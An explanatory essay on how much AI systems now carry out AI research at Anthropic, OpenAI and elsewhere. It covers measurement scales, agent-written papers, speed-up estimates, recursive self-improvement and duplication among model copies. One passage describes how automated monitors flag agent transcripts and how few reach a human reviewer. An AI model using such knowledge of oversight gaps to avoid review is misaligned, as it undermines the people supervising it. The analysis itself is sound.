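In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It used a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full autonomy. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explain the top three levels:

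| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the work, under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

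(Anthropic put the share at AL3 or above at more than 90%, and the figure for AL3 is the difference.)

In ordinary English, leading a project usually includes having a say in its aims. But at AL4 a person still writes the prompt and supervises the work, so the 26% is mainly relevant to the second question, who carries out the steps. Only AL5 would require the AI to find the problem itself.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company sampled its internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 model development tasks. It sorted these into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

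Using Claude to rate Claude is a weakness, because the rater may share the blind spots of the system it is rating. Written records may also leave out some of the most important work. If two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a line of research, the decision may take up one sentence in the records, while the coding that follows fills hundreds of pages. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but it measures a change in who does the work and doesn't show that Claude was responsible for 26% of Anthropic's progress.

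People supervising AI systems also can't watch every step. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors check the agents' actions for danger and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person. People judge the quality of the research separately, but with so many agents, they must judge mostly the finished product.

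### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the first and third questions, the company says explicitly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

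By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had worked less than the humans in total. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours an agent spends on a failed approach count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

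OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each of the agents' tasks would take a person and to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Tasks that take several days presumably need more intervention, so an "intern" that can do them still needs human help. High-level planning also made up very little of the text the agents produced.

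The agents seem to have replaced some human help. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power.

### Agents that could do everything except the research

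A well-defined task leaves out much of what makes research difficult. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no fixed route to an answer. The questions came from two papers, by separate groups of researchers, that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it has handled before. The agents got each paper's central question but not its findings, and the researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

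Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle but one, a software bug that Kirgis and colleagues fixed. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

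The papers were still poor. The researchers gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with ideas similar to the researchers' own early ones, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests that couldn't have shown whether they would work. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

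The agents also made little use of good criticism. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as that the agent had hand-picked its examples. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case developers could use AI reviewers to train better research agents. But they can't confirm this from two bad papers, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about both.

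The agents therefore did well on the second question and badly on the first and third. The study's main weakness is its small size. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failures probably weren't specific to Claude or to the software that ran it. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

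*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites more favourable evidence from Anthropic, which compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Making one good decision is easier than making good decisions for a week, since an agent that commits to a bad approach on the first day can waste the rest of the week. It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions. Agents have already beaten human experts on problems with a measurable goal, such as training a small language model faster.

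### Twice as fast as what?

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In November, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published an independent analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

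These two findings are compatible. METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, so its figure includes the effects of everything else that changed, such as more computing power. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded to METR's report by saying that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. By his account, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace could increase further. Anthropic removed a lot of detail from the published report, which makes it harder for others to check.

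Asking staff how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of people who used its model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

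Counts of code have the opposite problem, since they are precise but don't measure progress. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that its engineers added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research could still go less than twice as fast. Suppose writing code used to take half the time on a project, and everything else takes as long as before. If engineers write the code eight times as fast, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16, or 56%, of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. The figure of one half is invented, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a real bottleneck, as people at Anthropic could no longer review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

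### Does the process sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a stricter version of the fourth question. They want to know whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power both stayed the same. Their rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency.
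2. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
3. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again. This requires each point to add about 15%.

The estimate of how much each point adds to productivity comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

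At 9% per point, 4.5 points add only 47% to research effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore leads to about 0.56 of another doubling (Yudkowsky's k), so the gains would shrink with each round unless people kept adding researchers or computers.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and it applies to engineers' tasks rather than to research as a whole. For both reasons, the true figure was probably below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues also took their figure for the growth of software efficiency from a 2024 study. Their conclusion that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" is the best reading of poor data, and they don't rule out that it could become strong enough soon.

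Any acceleration from AI might be narrow. Computers can check automatically whether a program runs faster, so AI may improve rapidly at making programs faster while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. The acceleration could also be brief. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that use.

### More code, and narrower science

If AI only made it quicker to produce code and papers, it wouldn't necessarily lead to more invention. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

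Most of the extra code therefore did not lead to extra releases. Some of it may have improved existing programs, which a count of releases would not show. The result for downloads is harder to discount, but people have limited time to try new software, so downloads might not rise much even if the programs were better.

In science, the gap between individual and collective gains takes a different form. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, 2026) analyzes 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

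Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards questions for which plenty of data already exists. A biologist can train a model on a database of known protein structures, but a colleague with a new question and no data has nothing to train one on. This would make AI better at extending established fields than at starting new ones.

The figures for individual scientists are probably inflated, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. The narrowing is modest, and much of the AI in the study was machine learning that predates current language models. A system that can read widely and run its own experiments might help scientists enter unfamiliar fields, or it might lead even more of them to work on the same questions.

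### Mathematics and Lean

Mathematics is unusual because it has a cognitive technology that can check AI's work. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013, is a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs that a computer can verify step by step. It comes close to what Kenneth Iverson wanted, a notation good for mathematical reasoning and precise enough for a computer to run.

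The false proof that 2 = 1, which cancels a factor equal to zero, shows how Lean catches mistakes. Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. No such proof exists here, so Lean rejects the step.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts included Lean proofs, and the company warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. If checking each manuscript by hand took one mathematician a month, checking all 722 would take about 60 years. This is Martin Weitzman's problem of having more potential ideas than people can test, and Lean eases it by automating one kind of test, the checking of proofs.

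But Lean can answer only part of the third question. It can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions as written. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is interesting. A model could produce endless correct but uninteresting results about sums of particular large numbers.

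The number 722 is therefore a measure of output, like lines of code. It doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve, who picked the problems, or how many of the results other mathematicians will use. A proof of a long-standing conjecture would be a major contribution wherever the problem came from, as Descartes's solution to a problem from Pappus was. The clearest sign of an inventor in mathematics would be a new concept that others adopt because it helps them solve their own problems. Such adoption usually takes years to establish.

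### Are 30,000 copies like 30,000 people?

In Charles Jones's growth equation, the parameter λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Copies of one AI model may duplicate work more than people do, because they were all trained on the same data and tend to produce the same ideas first.

Suppose there are 100 possible approaches to a problem. Each person picks one at random, while each copy of an AI picks at random from the same ten that its training has made it favour. The table shows how many different approaches they would try on average:

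| Number of researchers | Approaches that people try | Approaches that copies try |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 26 | 9.6 |
| 300 | 95 | 10 |

Ten copies of an AI system try only about two-thirds as many approaches as ten people, and copies beyond about the thirtieth add almost nothing. If the solution lies outside the ten approaches the system favours, no number of copies will find it. Real people also have favourite approaches, and their training and fashions make them alike, so the real difference is smaller.

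*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2025) found a similar pattern. More than 100 researchers in language technology wrote or reviewed research ideas, and the reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. But when the model generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. An AI's best ideas can therefore look original even though asking for more soon brings repetition. The model tested dates from 2024, and later ones may repeat themselves less.

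Users can make copies of a model differ by giving them different instructions, information or tools. Combining models from several companies might also help, though probably less than users would hope. When Kirgis and colleagues replaced Claude with OpenAI's model, it made nearly all the same mistakes, including giving up too early on ambitious ideas.

Duplication matters much less when researchers already know what to try. A team with 30,000 settings to test can give a different one to each of 30,000 copies, and it doesn't matter that the copies think alike. Copies can also immediately share what they learn, which human researchers can't. That helps when one of them finds a better method, but in Derex and Boyd's experiment, groups whose members could all see each other's work settled on one approach too early. A large population of copies is likely to be most useful for testing possibilities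 that somebody else, or at least a different model, has listed.
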